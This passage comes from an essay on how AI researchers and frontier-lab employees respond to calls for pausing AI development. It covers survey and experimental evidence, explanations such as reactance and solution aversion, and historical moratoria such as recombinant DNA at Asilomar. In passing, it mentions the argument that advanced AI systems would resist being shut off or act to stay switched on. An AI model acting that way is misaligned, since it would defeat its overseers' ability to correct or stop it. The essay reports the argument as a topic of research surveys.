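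The participants' favourite was "More Is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by the AI researcher Sam Bowman. They tended not to like the essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which were popular among people already worried about AI. They commented that they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fears.

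These preferences fit Silvia's finding that similarity reduces resistance, and the idea that frightening messages can put people off. But the introductions differed in several ways at once. Compared with Carlsmith's essay, Steinhardt's posts had a different author, tone and evidence, and a much less alarming conclusion. Online commenters pointed out that Steinhardt discussed AI risk only in part of the last of his four posts. Researchers may have liked the series because it gave them less to disagree with.

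One of these readers suggested giving the same articles to different researchers under different authors' names. This would separate the effect of the author from that of the argument. Gates agreed that status and expertise probably mattered, but doubted that a larger test of this kind would be affordable.

The ratings of Gates's own talk may also be too high, because Gates ran the survey, exchanged emails with the participants and had not yet paid them when they rated it. Gates doubted that this made much difference, since participants seemed happy to criticise the talk, but some may still have been polite.

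Liking a warning is also different from being persuaded by it. Ruth might enjoy Steinhardt's posts and keep working as before, or dislike Carlsmith's essay and still be thinking about it months later. Gates and Burns did not compare people's opinions before and after reading, so they couldn't tell whether the reading had persuaded anyone.

The participants' dislike of fear is not clear evidence of reactance either. A researcher who calls an essay "speculative" is criticising its evidence, and may be right. Gates and Burns did not ask whether the essays seemed to threaten the reader's freedom.

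### What changed after a long conversation

Gates had interviewed 97 researchers earlier that year, in February and March. Ninety-two came from a list of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and five from informal recommendations. Gates asked when they expected AGI and what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them off.

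The researchers were split on both arguments. Some thought developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work or find them during testing. Others thought nobody would give a system an objective that would make it resist being shut off.

Five to six months later, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so the excitement that followed its release can't explain these answers. Some people also seem to have changed their minds during the interview. Of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never arrive, nine also gave an estimate of when it might.

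The results are encouraging for anyone who wants to discuss AI risk with researchers, but the figures are probably too favourable. People who agree to a long interview about the future of AI may be more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. The participants reported their own changes of mind, and some may have wanted to please Gates. A "lasting effect" could also mean that someone became more sceptical. The study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many participants would have changed their beliefs over those months anyway.

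When Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds during the interview, 24 said they had. But Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to have changed their minds, especially if they seemed frustrated, and those people are the most relevant to a study of reactance. Still, few participants were frustrated enough to cut off contact, since 95% responded when Gates contacted them again.

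A long conversation should also provoke less reactance than a public demand. Gates asked researchers what they thought, let them object and did not ask them to stop their work. Someone who reads "All labs must stop now" can't ask which systems it covers or explain why her own project is harmless. If she has already dismissed the idea in front of her colleagues, she may also be embarrassed to change her mind. In a private interview she can try out a new opinion without committing to it.

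Gates did not compare the interviews with a pause call, so the difference between their effects remains a prediction. But the interviews do show that researchers who reject an argument about AI risk can later change their minds. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that any discussion of the danger makes researchers defensive.

The interviews suggest another obstacle to pause calls. Of 55 researchers who answered a question about working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), 13 were potentially interested. Those who weren't often said that they had other priorities or that the problem was not theirs to solve. Many researchers believed that companies, governments or society in general would prevent things from getting out of control. Someone who believes this has little reason to stop work, even if the request doesn't annoy her.

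### A randomised test of four readings

Field came closer to testing how warnings affect researchers, because he assigned readings at random. His participants first rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated." They then read one of four passages:

- Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, explaining why advanced AI might not do what people want
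- an older warning by Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a vivid and emotional account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- an article from the magazine WIRED that did not mention AGI or existential risk, as a comparison

Afterwards the participants rated the nine statements again. On average they were slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and no passage was clearly more effective than the others. Even Aschenbrenner's account produced no measurable backlash.

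Field thinks the lack of change may show that researchers hold stable worldviews, and that some of them may be defensive. The experiment was too small to support this interpretation. Only 87 people continued past the readings, or about 22 for each passage. A comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is about 0.84 or more. The earlier ratings make the experiment more sensitive, but it could still easily have missed a modest boomerang effect, or an effect as large as the 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals.

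The other 24 participants may have left because they were busy, but if some left because a passage annoyed them, the remaining participants' responses would make the passages look more acceptable than they were.

Some comments about the readings were hostile. One participant wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another said it was naive to predict the future by extending a line on a graph. A researcher using the standard measure of reactance would count both as negative thoughts, although neither person complained about pressure or a loss of freedom. A third participant objected that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" overtook it. This is closer to a complaint about freedom, but it is also an argument about competition that someone could make calmly.

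None of the four passages simply demanded that the reader stop work, and Field did not measure whether readers felt angry or felt that their freedom was threatened. His experiment therefore tested whether information about AI risk changes researchers' beliefs, but not how they react when someone tells them to stop.

### Why researchers disagree about the danger

Field's survey is more informative about the views researchers already hold. He found that their beliefs tended to fall into two clusters. Researchers who saw future AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that people could always turn off a badly behaved system, that warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and that AGI should come soon. Others expected advanced AI to act more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself, and wanted more caution.

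Researchers who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent could both reject a pause call, but for different reasons. The first group would see little to gain from stopping, whereas the second might accept the danger but doubt that a pause would prevent it. A test of reactance should therefore begin by asking what people believe about AI.

The two groups disagreed less than public arguments might suggest. Overall, 77% of participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people overstated those risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. Hostility to a pause is therefore a poor guide to researchers' views of safety work in general.

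Field also found that many researchers did not know basic AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, the theory that intelligent systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation of −.23).

Field suggests that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, explaining the arguments clearly might win more support than softening the tone of a demand. But a correlation of −.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

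The way Field recruited people adds to the doubt. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme in which he carried out the survey. They knew more of the terms and were much more worried than the other participants, so even a few of them could strengthen the correlation.

The survey contains little evidence about frontier companies. Only 18 participants worked in industry, and judging by the percentages, just 14 of them answered the question about when to build AGI. Of those, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics, but that 36% would be only five people. If two of them had answered differently, the percentages for the two groups would have been about the same.

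### People inside the frontier companies

The views of frontier-company employees matter more to the success of a pause but are harder to measure. The July 2026 statement on tools for a slowdown, described in Nolan's (2026) *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reflects only the views of those who signed it.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned about AI risk, has published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, describes several of them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Witte would probably describe this as danger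 control, because Nanda is trying to reduce the risk without stopping his work.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance at about half. He also rejects the claim, common among people building AI, that stopping alone would be pointless. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that they could stop on their own.

The interviews don't show how common either view is. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. Engineers who are tired of all talk of extinction would probably not volunteer.

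*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (May 2026) proposes a pledge by individual frontier researchers to pause their work if certain conditions are met. The first step was to ask for feedback on whether researchers would find any version acceptable. This could lead to better evidence, because researchers' answers to specific versions would reveal more about the conditions they want than their answers to a general question about speed. But people may sign a conditional pledge because they expect the conditions never to be met, so even a popular pledge might not lead to a pause.

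### How many researchers a proper test would need

A basic test of reactance would randomly assign AI researchers to read either a forceful or a mild version of the same pause call. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d, using the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Halving the effect size d makes the required groups four times as large.

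The pooled effect of forceful wording on reactance was r = .20, or d ≈ 0.41, and detecting an effect of that size requires about 94 people in each group. Detecting the estimated loss of support, d = 0.09, requires about 1,900 per group by the same formula, as mentioned earlier. The table compares these group sizes with those that existing samples could provide.

| People in each group | Smallest d with an 80% chance of detection |
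|---|---|
| 22 (Field's readings) | 0.84 |
| 94 | 0.41 |
| 790 (half of AI Impacts' sample) | 0.14 |
| About 1,900 | 0.09 |

The smaller test is practical. AI Impacts got usable answers from about 8% of the addresses it contacted. At that rate, recruiting 188 people would take roughly 2,400 invitations. A test of lost support would need nearly 3,900 participants and about 49,000 invitations, more than twice as many as AI Impacts sent.

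The smaller test, with 94 people in each group, has less than a 10% chance of detecting a d of 0.09. It would therefore probably show that forceful wording made researchers angrier, but not whether the anger reduced support for the pause.

The larger test needs fewer people if researchers also measure support before people read the call. If the two measurements had a correlation of .8, about 700 people in each group would be enough. But asking about a pause and then presenting an argument for one makes the attempt to persuade more obvious, which could itself increase resistance. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking the first question several weeks earlier, among questions on other subjects.

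Even with this reduction, the test would need 1,400 people. Recruiting that many academic researchers is probably feasible, but recruiting that many from frontier companies would be much harder. A test of both groups would need enough frontier-company employees to show whether they react differently, because an average of mostly academics could hide a strong reaction among the people who would have to stop.

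## What else could explain builders' opposition?

A builder can oppose a pause for at least four reasons other than reactance. She may have weighed the arguments and found them weak. She may dislike the idea of a pause so much that she doubts AI is dangerous. She may also stand to lose money or status, or resent the suggestion that her work is wrong. Her public statements could be much the same whether she is motivated by reactance or by any of these reasons. An experiment that varied only the wording of a pause call could therefore detect reactance, but it could not show how much of the opposition reactance explains.

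### Reasoned disagreement

Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, might accept that AI could cause human extinction and still oppose a pause. One reason might be that a pause would delay AI's benefits. Gans (2024) notes that economists who study innovation usually worry that new technology arrives too slowly, whereas people who call for a pause think AI is arriving too fast.

Imagine that AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and that a six-month pause delays this benefit by six months. The pause then costs 500,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, it saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

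500,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 16,000

This standard is easy to meet for anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is several percent and that a pause would noticeably reduce it. The lost benefits are a strong argument against a pause only for someone who thinks the danger is tiny or that a pause would barely reduce it.

Ruth's better argument is about enforcement. Suppose she sees a 10% chance that every developer would obey a pause, which would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. Otherwise only the careful developers would stop, the others would take the lead, and the risk would rise by 0.2 points. The expected change in risk is

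(0.1 × −1) + (0.9 × 0.2) = +0.08 percentage points

Suppose an engineer estimates that a pause would make extinction slightly more likely, but that it would make extinction less likely if the chance of everyone obeying it were above about 17%. Two engineers who agree completely about the danger could then take opposite sides because one puts that chance at 10% and the other at 25%. These numbers are invented, but someone could take extinction seriously and still oppose a pause for this kind of reason, without any irritation or denial.

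*On the political feasibility of stopping AI* challenges estimates like Ruth's 10%. It argues that people often reason about policy as if the danger weren't real, even when they believe it is. If the public came to believe there was a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, it might support measures that now look extreme, such as getting rid of advanced AI chips. The challenge is reasonable, but Ruth has to predict what governments will believe as well as what is true. She could think the danger is real but that most politicians will recognise it too late.

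People can take a side first and find reasons afterwards, which weakens this explanation. A good argument against a pause may not be what convinced the person making it. If Ruth saw a credible plan for enforcement and still opposed a pause just as strongly, enforcement was probably not her main objection, though she might have other good reasons.

### Why a diagnosis of reactance doesn't answer the argument

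A campaigner might tell Ruth, "You only say that because you don't like being told what to do." Even if the campaigner is right about her feelings, they don't affect whether every developer would obey a pause. The campaigner has committed what philosophers call the genetic fallacy by judging her argument by its origin instead of its merits.

The diagnosis is also hard to refute. If Ruth gets angry, the campaigner can treat that as confirmation, and if she stays calm, he can say she is hiding her anger. Her objections would even raise her score on the standard measure of reactance.

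Other explanations based on motives have the same problem. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts objections to AI risk into six categories. One of them, "biased objections", includes the claims that most AI researchers are not worried and that safety work slows research down. Both claims could be true whatever the motives of the people who make them, and surveys can test the first. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers the danger serious, also argues with sceptics on the merits. For example, when they say that superintelligence is centuries away, he replies that making it safe may take even longer.

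Ruth's motives do matter if she asks people to take her word for something. If she says only "I build these systems, and a pause won't work", her audience has to rely on her judgment, and any sign that anger or money has distorted it is a reason to trust her less. If she explains her reasoning, they can check it themselves.

### Solution aversion

Solution aversion means doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) ran four studies to test whether this could explain why American Republicans are more sceptical than Democrats about climate science.

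Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes one of the experiments. Participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, followed by a proposed remedy. Among Republicans, 22% said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it was a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

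Liberals did something similar in an experiment about crime. Those who supported gun control were more likely to play down the frequency of violent home break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. So solution aversion does not seem to be limited to conservatives.

The samples were small, with 120 to 188 people per experiment. If half the participants in the climate experiment were Republicans, only about 30 to 47 Republicans read each version. The 33-point gap would then have a margin of error of around 20 points, so the true effect could be large or fairly modest.

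A Republican might also use the proposed remedy to judge how credible a forecast's source is. If he thinks people who want carbon taxes tend to exaggerate warming, he has a reason to discount a forecast presented alongside a proposal for a carbon tax. He could be wrong about those people, but he would be judging the forecast's credibility, not denying a problem to avoid its solution.

*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) extended the finding with four experiments on issues that had not previously divided liberals and conservatives. The issues became divisive once the researchers paired them with a liberal or conservative solution. People considered a problem less important if they disliked the solution and more important if they liked it. Campbell and Kay worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

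Other researchers have found similar effects, though none seems to have repeated the original experiment exactly. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, interviewed Graham Dixon about a study in which free-market solutions made conservatives more accepting of climate change. Earth Island Journal's *If We Could Fix Climate Change With a Flick of a Switch* reports that Dan Kahan and colleagues found conservatives more willing to accept climate science after reading about geoengineering (large-scale technological intervention in the climate).

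Kahan's study also shows how hard it is to change only the remedy. According to Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, the invented news story that participants read presented geoengineering as certain to work and as a way for consumers and businesses to avoid heavy costs. Participants may have responded to the promise of a cheap and certain fix as much as to its fit with their values.

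In 2026 Voit and colleagues tried to replicate a related finding, that appeals to conservative values make conservatives more favourable to environmental protection. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this as a failed replication. They changed the moral language of the appeal rather than the proposed solution, so their result does not refute solution aversion, but it is a reason for caution about small studies of how to persuade conservatives.

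If solution aversion affects AI builders, a call for a pause should lower their estimate of the danger as well as their support for the pause. Sam Altman's public statements don't fit this, since he criticised the pause proposed in 2023 but soon afterwards signed a statement warning of extinction from AI. Other builders may have become more sceptical about the danger, but it would take an experiment to find out.

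Solution aversion and reactance can look alike, because denying a danger is also a way to restore a threatened freedom. But solution aversion can affect people whom the remedy would not restrict. For example, a retired teacher who distrusts government and never wanted to train a model might become sceptical about AI risk after hearing that the remedy is a federal ban on training.

### Money and careers

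AI builders' salaries, shares, research funding and reputations depend on continued development. Yampolskiy compares them to tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products caused. He reports that some senior researchers got in touch about a paper on deliberately harmful AI because they worried about its effect on the funding and development of AI research. This is direct evidence that some researchers considered the financial consequences of talking about danger. But it is only an anecdote, and Yampolskiy does not measure whether researchers with more to lose are more sceptical of AI risk.

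Self-interest may also encourage companies to emphasise danger. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with American cigarette executives, who decided in 1953 to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies have instead filled public debate with future risks. If self-interest can explain both denial and alarm, we can't use it to predict either unless we specify who gains and how. For example, a leading company might gain from safety rules that burden smaller rivals, while one of its engineers would lose if a pause reduced the value of her shares.

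The best experimental evidence on whether self-interest distorts beliefs comes from research on climate change, which found no such effect. *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) studied 4,000 American adults. In one part of the experiment, about 800 people could keep $20 that would otherwise go to fighting climate change. A control group of the same size could only divide $20 between two climate charities. The researchers then asked both groups, without warning, how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming, and paid them for accuracy.

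People who had just taken the money had a motive to believe that many scientists were doubtful, since this would make their choice seem less harmful. About 41% of those who could take the money did. But the group that could take it guessed an average of 33.3 doubters, fewer than the control group's 35.6, which was the opposite of the predicted effect.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 5.3 fewer doubting scientists in 100 to 0.8 more. If only the people who took the money distorted their beliefs, the upper limit implies that they shifted their estimates by an average of about two scientists in 100. Self-interest also did not increase demand for a video that played down climate change. About 50% of people who could take the money chose that video, compared with 51% of those who could not.

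These results suggest that self-interest can affect what people do without affecting what they believe. Ruth might believe that her work is dangerous but continue because she has a mortgage. She would then oppose a pause out of self-interest, but it would be a mistake to accuse her of deceiving herself.

The obvious weakness is that $20 is very little compared with a career. Stoetzer and Zimmermann partly addressed this by looking at household income, since $20 matters more to poorer people, and found no clear sign that poorer participants distorted their beliefs more. But an engineer with valuable shares has a much stronger motive and years to talk herself into a convenient belief, and nobody pays her for accuracy. The University of Bonn (2024), where Zimmermann works, suggests that disbelief in climate change may instead be part of some people's identity. Optimism about technology could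 similarly be part of an engineer's identity, and she might defend it even with no money at stake.

The employees who asked in July 2026 for tools to slow AI development could lose money from a slowdown, so financial interest does not determine everyone's position. However, they gave up little by asking for the tools.

### Resentment of an implied accusation

A request to stop building AI implies that building it is wrong, or at least reckless. Builders may resent the implication even if nobody accuses them directly. In a 2012 paper, the psychologists Julia Minson and Benoît Monin called such resentment "do-gooder derogation" and studied it in meat eaters' opinions of vegetarians.

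In the first study, 47% of participants volunteered negative words about vegetarians. Participants who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior used more negative words. The causation could run in either direction, because someone who already dislikes vegetarians may assume that they are smug. To address this problem, the second study asked some participants to predict how vegetarians would judge meat eaters before rating vegetarians, and others to do so afterwards. Those who predicted the judgment first gave vegetarians lower ratings.

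Experiments published in 2008 by Monin and two colleagues suggest that people feel this resentment when they are implicated themselves. Participants who had gone along with an objectionable task disliked someone who refused it on principle, but observers did not. The dislike disappeared when participants had first described a trait or value that was important to them. Yampolskiy quotes a similar suggestion about AI from the risk researcher Seth Baum, who thinks that people with a secure sense of self-worth are more open to threatening information.

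For Ruth, the equivalent of the vegetarian might be a colleague who resigned over safety. He hasn't asked her to do anything, so he hasn't threatened her freedom, but she may still feel judged and decide that he is self-righteous. This is the clearest difference from reactance, which requires such a threat. Even a courteous pause call could therefore provoke resentment if its readers heard an accusation in it.

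Minson and Monin measured opinions of vegetarians, not of meat, so their study doesn't show that an implied reproach changes opinions on the issue itself. Someone may find vegetarians irritating and still eat less meat because of their arguments. In the same way, Ruth could dislike her former colleague and gradually come to agree with him. Kim and colleagues found that a personal insult caused a boomerang effect, which is better evidence that an accusation can change opinions, but an open insult is harsher than an implied reproach.

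Sceptics were insulting people who warn about AI before the pause calls began in 2023. A list Yampolskiy published in 2021 includes "fearmongers", "paranoid" and "AI weenies". These insults look like derogation of do-gooders, but they can't be a response to calls that came later. If similar language appears in replies to those calls, it would help to check whether the same people were already using it.

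### How to tell the five explanations apart

Each explanation predicts what would happen if a researcher changed one feature of a pause call and kept the rest the same.

| Explanation | What the researcher changes | Example | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | Only the wording | "You must stop" or "We invite you to stop" | Forceful wording makes builders feel less free, angrier and more opposed |
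| Solution aversion | Only the remedy | A halt run by a government or an equally strict halt run by private insurers | Builders' belief in the danger changes with the remedy |
| Financial and career interest | Only the stakes | Builders lose pay and shares during the pause or receive full compensation | Compensation increases support |
| Reasoned disagreement | Only the evidence or the enforcement plan | A plan that could detect cheating or one with an obvious loophole | The better plan increases support more than the flawed one |
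| Defensiveness at an accusation | Only the blame | Builders are "reckless" or "caught in a race" | Support increases, and hostility to the campaigners falls, when the blame is gone |

The test of solution aversion has to compare two equally strict remedies. If a researcher compared a ban with extra funding for safety research, builders might prefer the funding because it left them free to work, which reactance would also predict. Similarly, the test of reasoned disagreement needs a plan with a loophole. Builders might welcome any detailed plan because it seemed respectful, but only those weighing its merits would notice the loophole.

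Even careful changes to a message can have side effects. Describing builders as "caught in a race" removes the blame, but it also strengthens the case for stopping everyone together. Offering full compensation to protect builders' income could make the whole proposal look better planned. Researchers could detect some of these problems by asking participants whether they felt pressured or blamed, and whether they expected to lose money.

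Several explanations can be true of the same person. Ruth might have a sound objection to the enforcement plan, shares she would hate to lose and a strong dislike of being lectured. An experiment could vary all five features independently, with half of the participants receiving each version of a feature. The researcher could then estimate how much each feature mattered on average, and whether forceful wording had a worse effect when it came with blame.

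### Two published objections

The tests require two versions of a message, but a published objection responds to only one. Two replies to the 2023 letter show how little we can infer about motives from an article alone, though neither comes from someone writing as an AI builder.

Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* argues that predictions of doom have a poor record. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century, and in 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would die from famine in the 1970s. The article says the letter calling for a pause demanded almost perfect foresight, because it asked for confidence that AI's effects would be positive before anyone developed more powerful systems. It argues that developers should learn by trial and error instead.

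We can assess this argument whatever the writer's motives. Its weakness is that it lists only warnings that proved wrong. A fair test would also count those that proved correct, although nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Russell's forecast gave humanity a one in four chance of surviving, so our survival does not prove that he had the odds wrong. Trial and error works only if people survive the errors, and whether they would is the point in dispute.

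Reason is a libertarian magazine, so its writers might oppose a government moratorium whatever the evidence. The article disputes both the danger and the remedy, as solution aversion would predict, but someone who had calmly studied past forecasts could do the same. We can't tell whether solution aversion explains the article without knowing how the writer would have judged the danger if the letter had proposed a free-market remedy.

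The other three explanations, reactance, interest and defensiveness, are less likely, mainly because a journalist wrote the article. A pause would not have stopped his work, taken away his job or implied that he was reckless. He does defend developers, saying that they are "not oblivious to the risks", but he could believe this without feeling accused himself. All three explanations would be plausible if Ruth had published the same article under her own name.

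The online magazine Big Think published an objection based on psychology, arguing that when people can imagine a bad enough outcome, they decide the risk isn't worth taking, even if the outcome is very unlikely or has no basis in reality. The piece also calls the letter an "unreasonable recommendation" that avoids the real problem.

Explaining the signatories' alarm this way has the same flaw as blaming builders' opposition on reactance. Fear may well have led some people to sign, but AI could still be dangerous. Avoiding an unlikely disaster can also be sensible if the disaster is bad enough. A 1% chance of killing everyone amounts to an average of 80 million deaths, so the argument depends on whether the danger is negligible, which a theory about fear can't show.

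As with Reason's article, the objection could come from reasoned disagreement or from dislike of the remedy. Its harsh tone is weak evidence of reactance, because people also write harshly about arguments they think are bad. To call it reactance, we would need some sign that the writer felt a loss of freedom and would have responded more mildly to a politer letter.

Reason quotes Altman, the only AI builder whose views it presents at length, in support of continuing cautiously instead of pausing. But Altman wrote the quoted passage, about "massive risks" and learning from less powerful systems, in February 2023. The letter appeared in March, so reactance to it can't explain the view he expressed there.

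## What happened when scientists in other fields were asked to stop?

Scientists in other fields have sometimes stopped work that might be dangerous, most readily when the people asking did the same work and wanted to postpone only a few experiments. When a limit came from outside the field, or had no clear end, scientists more often organised against it. Disputes over recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research, solar geoengineering and mirror life roughly fit this pattern. Reactance could explain it, but nobody measured how angry or threatened the scientists felt, and some requests would have required them to give up much more than others.

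### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 the cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to object to one of the first plans to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. Berg's laboratory intended to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he talked to other colleagues and postponed the experiment. His response suggests that people can be irritated by a request and still agree to it.

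Three years later Berg made a similar request of his whole field. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They asked colleagues only to think carefully before using other animal DNA.

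The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The eleven signatories also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew roughly when the question would come up again. They admitted that they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risks, and that colleagues might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

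The scientists who asked for the pause were giving up work of their own. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had developed the simplest way to make recombinant DNA, and David Baltimore set aside polio studies that used it. The published wording was milder than some of the private discussion. Berg recalled that at the planning meeting, the biologist Norton Zinder had said that if they had any guts they would "tell people not to do these experiments".

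Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. This is hard to verify, since anyone who secretly continued had good reason to hide it.

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes two very different reactions to the same request. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, wrote a 16-page memorandum in which he pledged to stop experiments he was already doing and argued for stricter limits. In Britain, Ephraim Anderson complained that the signatories could have been less pompous. He was annoyed partly because *Nature* had accidentally dropped a word from its version of the request, which made it look as if the signatories wanted to ban research he had done for years.

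### How the moratorium ended

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what to do next. Many worried that specialists in other areas would restrict their work. So if a field is divided enough, scientists can feel that even a limit set by their colleagues comes from outsiders.

Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that such recommendations would become legislation. Both warned that regulating risks nobody could quantify might bring police into the laboratory, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015).

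On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that the government would insist on a say. Fredrickson writes that these warnings made the scientists more determined to unite and show that they could finish what they had started. The next morning they agreed overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, while still deferring some experiments. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen, although Cohen objected that he could not support something before seeing the wording.

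Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". His change of mind suggests that people who agree to a limit may not keep accepting it. He may have felt that his freedom was threatened once other people began to write the rules, or he may have decided that the danger was small.

Scientists who wanted a longer moratorium had much less success. Bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists from a group called Science for the People wrote to the conference, asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had more influence over the research. One of them, Jonathan Beckwith, had led the first team to isolate a gene. The participants never formally discussed the letter, so being an insider was evidently not enough to make a demand for broader limits acceptable.

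### Cambridge and Congress

In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a containment laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who had long quarrelled with Harvard, called a public hearing. It took place on 23 June, the day the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines based on the work at Asilomar.

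On 2 July, Berg (1976) wrote to the mayor and council, accusing the council of considering "suppression of a serious and responsible search for new knowledge". He asked what scientific, artistic or political inquiry "self-appointed vigilante groups" would condemn next. He also told the council to consider whom some of the scientists opposing the research really spoke for.

Berg's response resembles reactance more closely than most of the AI builders' statements described earlier. He named a freedom, warned that one restriction would lead to others, as in Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, and questioned his opponents' motives. He also called the risks mostly conjectural, which could look like denial of the danger.

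But Berg had made much the same judgment in 1974, when he and his colleagues wrote that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. He also had a substantive objection. NIH guidelines now required special containment and weakened bacteria for most experiments, and Berg thought they were already stricter than the evidence justified. He could therefore have supported a pause before the guidelines existed and opposed one afterwards without changing his principles. He ended by suggesting that the council help monitor compliance with the guidelines instead.

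The council imposed a three-month moratorium and later extended it by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Researchers from Harvard and MIT responded with a publicity campaign. They set up counters in the street, debated their opponents on the radio and invited council representatives to their laboratories. Gizmodo reports that Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard scientist, moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy. Moving let him avoid the restriction, which would not have been possible under a worldwide moratorium.

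Not every affected scientist opposed the council. The Harvard biologist Ruth Hubbard told it that she was "frankly terrified" of the research. The council appointed a board of local residents, who heard 75 hours of testimony and unanimously recommended allowing the work under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February 1977 the council made almost all of the board's recommendations law. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci's amendment to ban the research completely had failed.

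Meanwhile, members of Congress were proposing national controls. One resolution included fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the NIH guidelines, and a bill by Senator Edward Kennedy would have created a commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Berg told Congress that attempts to govern the content and methods of research would "stultify the creativity and initiative" that had made recombinant DNA possible. In a letter to the Senate, Lederberg (1977) warned of the danger to scientific freedom.

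Their view was widely shared among the biologists at two of that period's Gordon Conferences, annual research meetings in New Hampshire. Sullivan reports in *Legislative the Laboratories* that 277 participants signed protests against the proposed laws. At one meeting, 140 of the 164 biologists signed, or about 85%. The other 137 signers were specialists in nucleic acids, the subject of the 1973 Gordon Conference whose participants had started the whole process by asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards.

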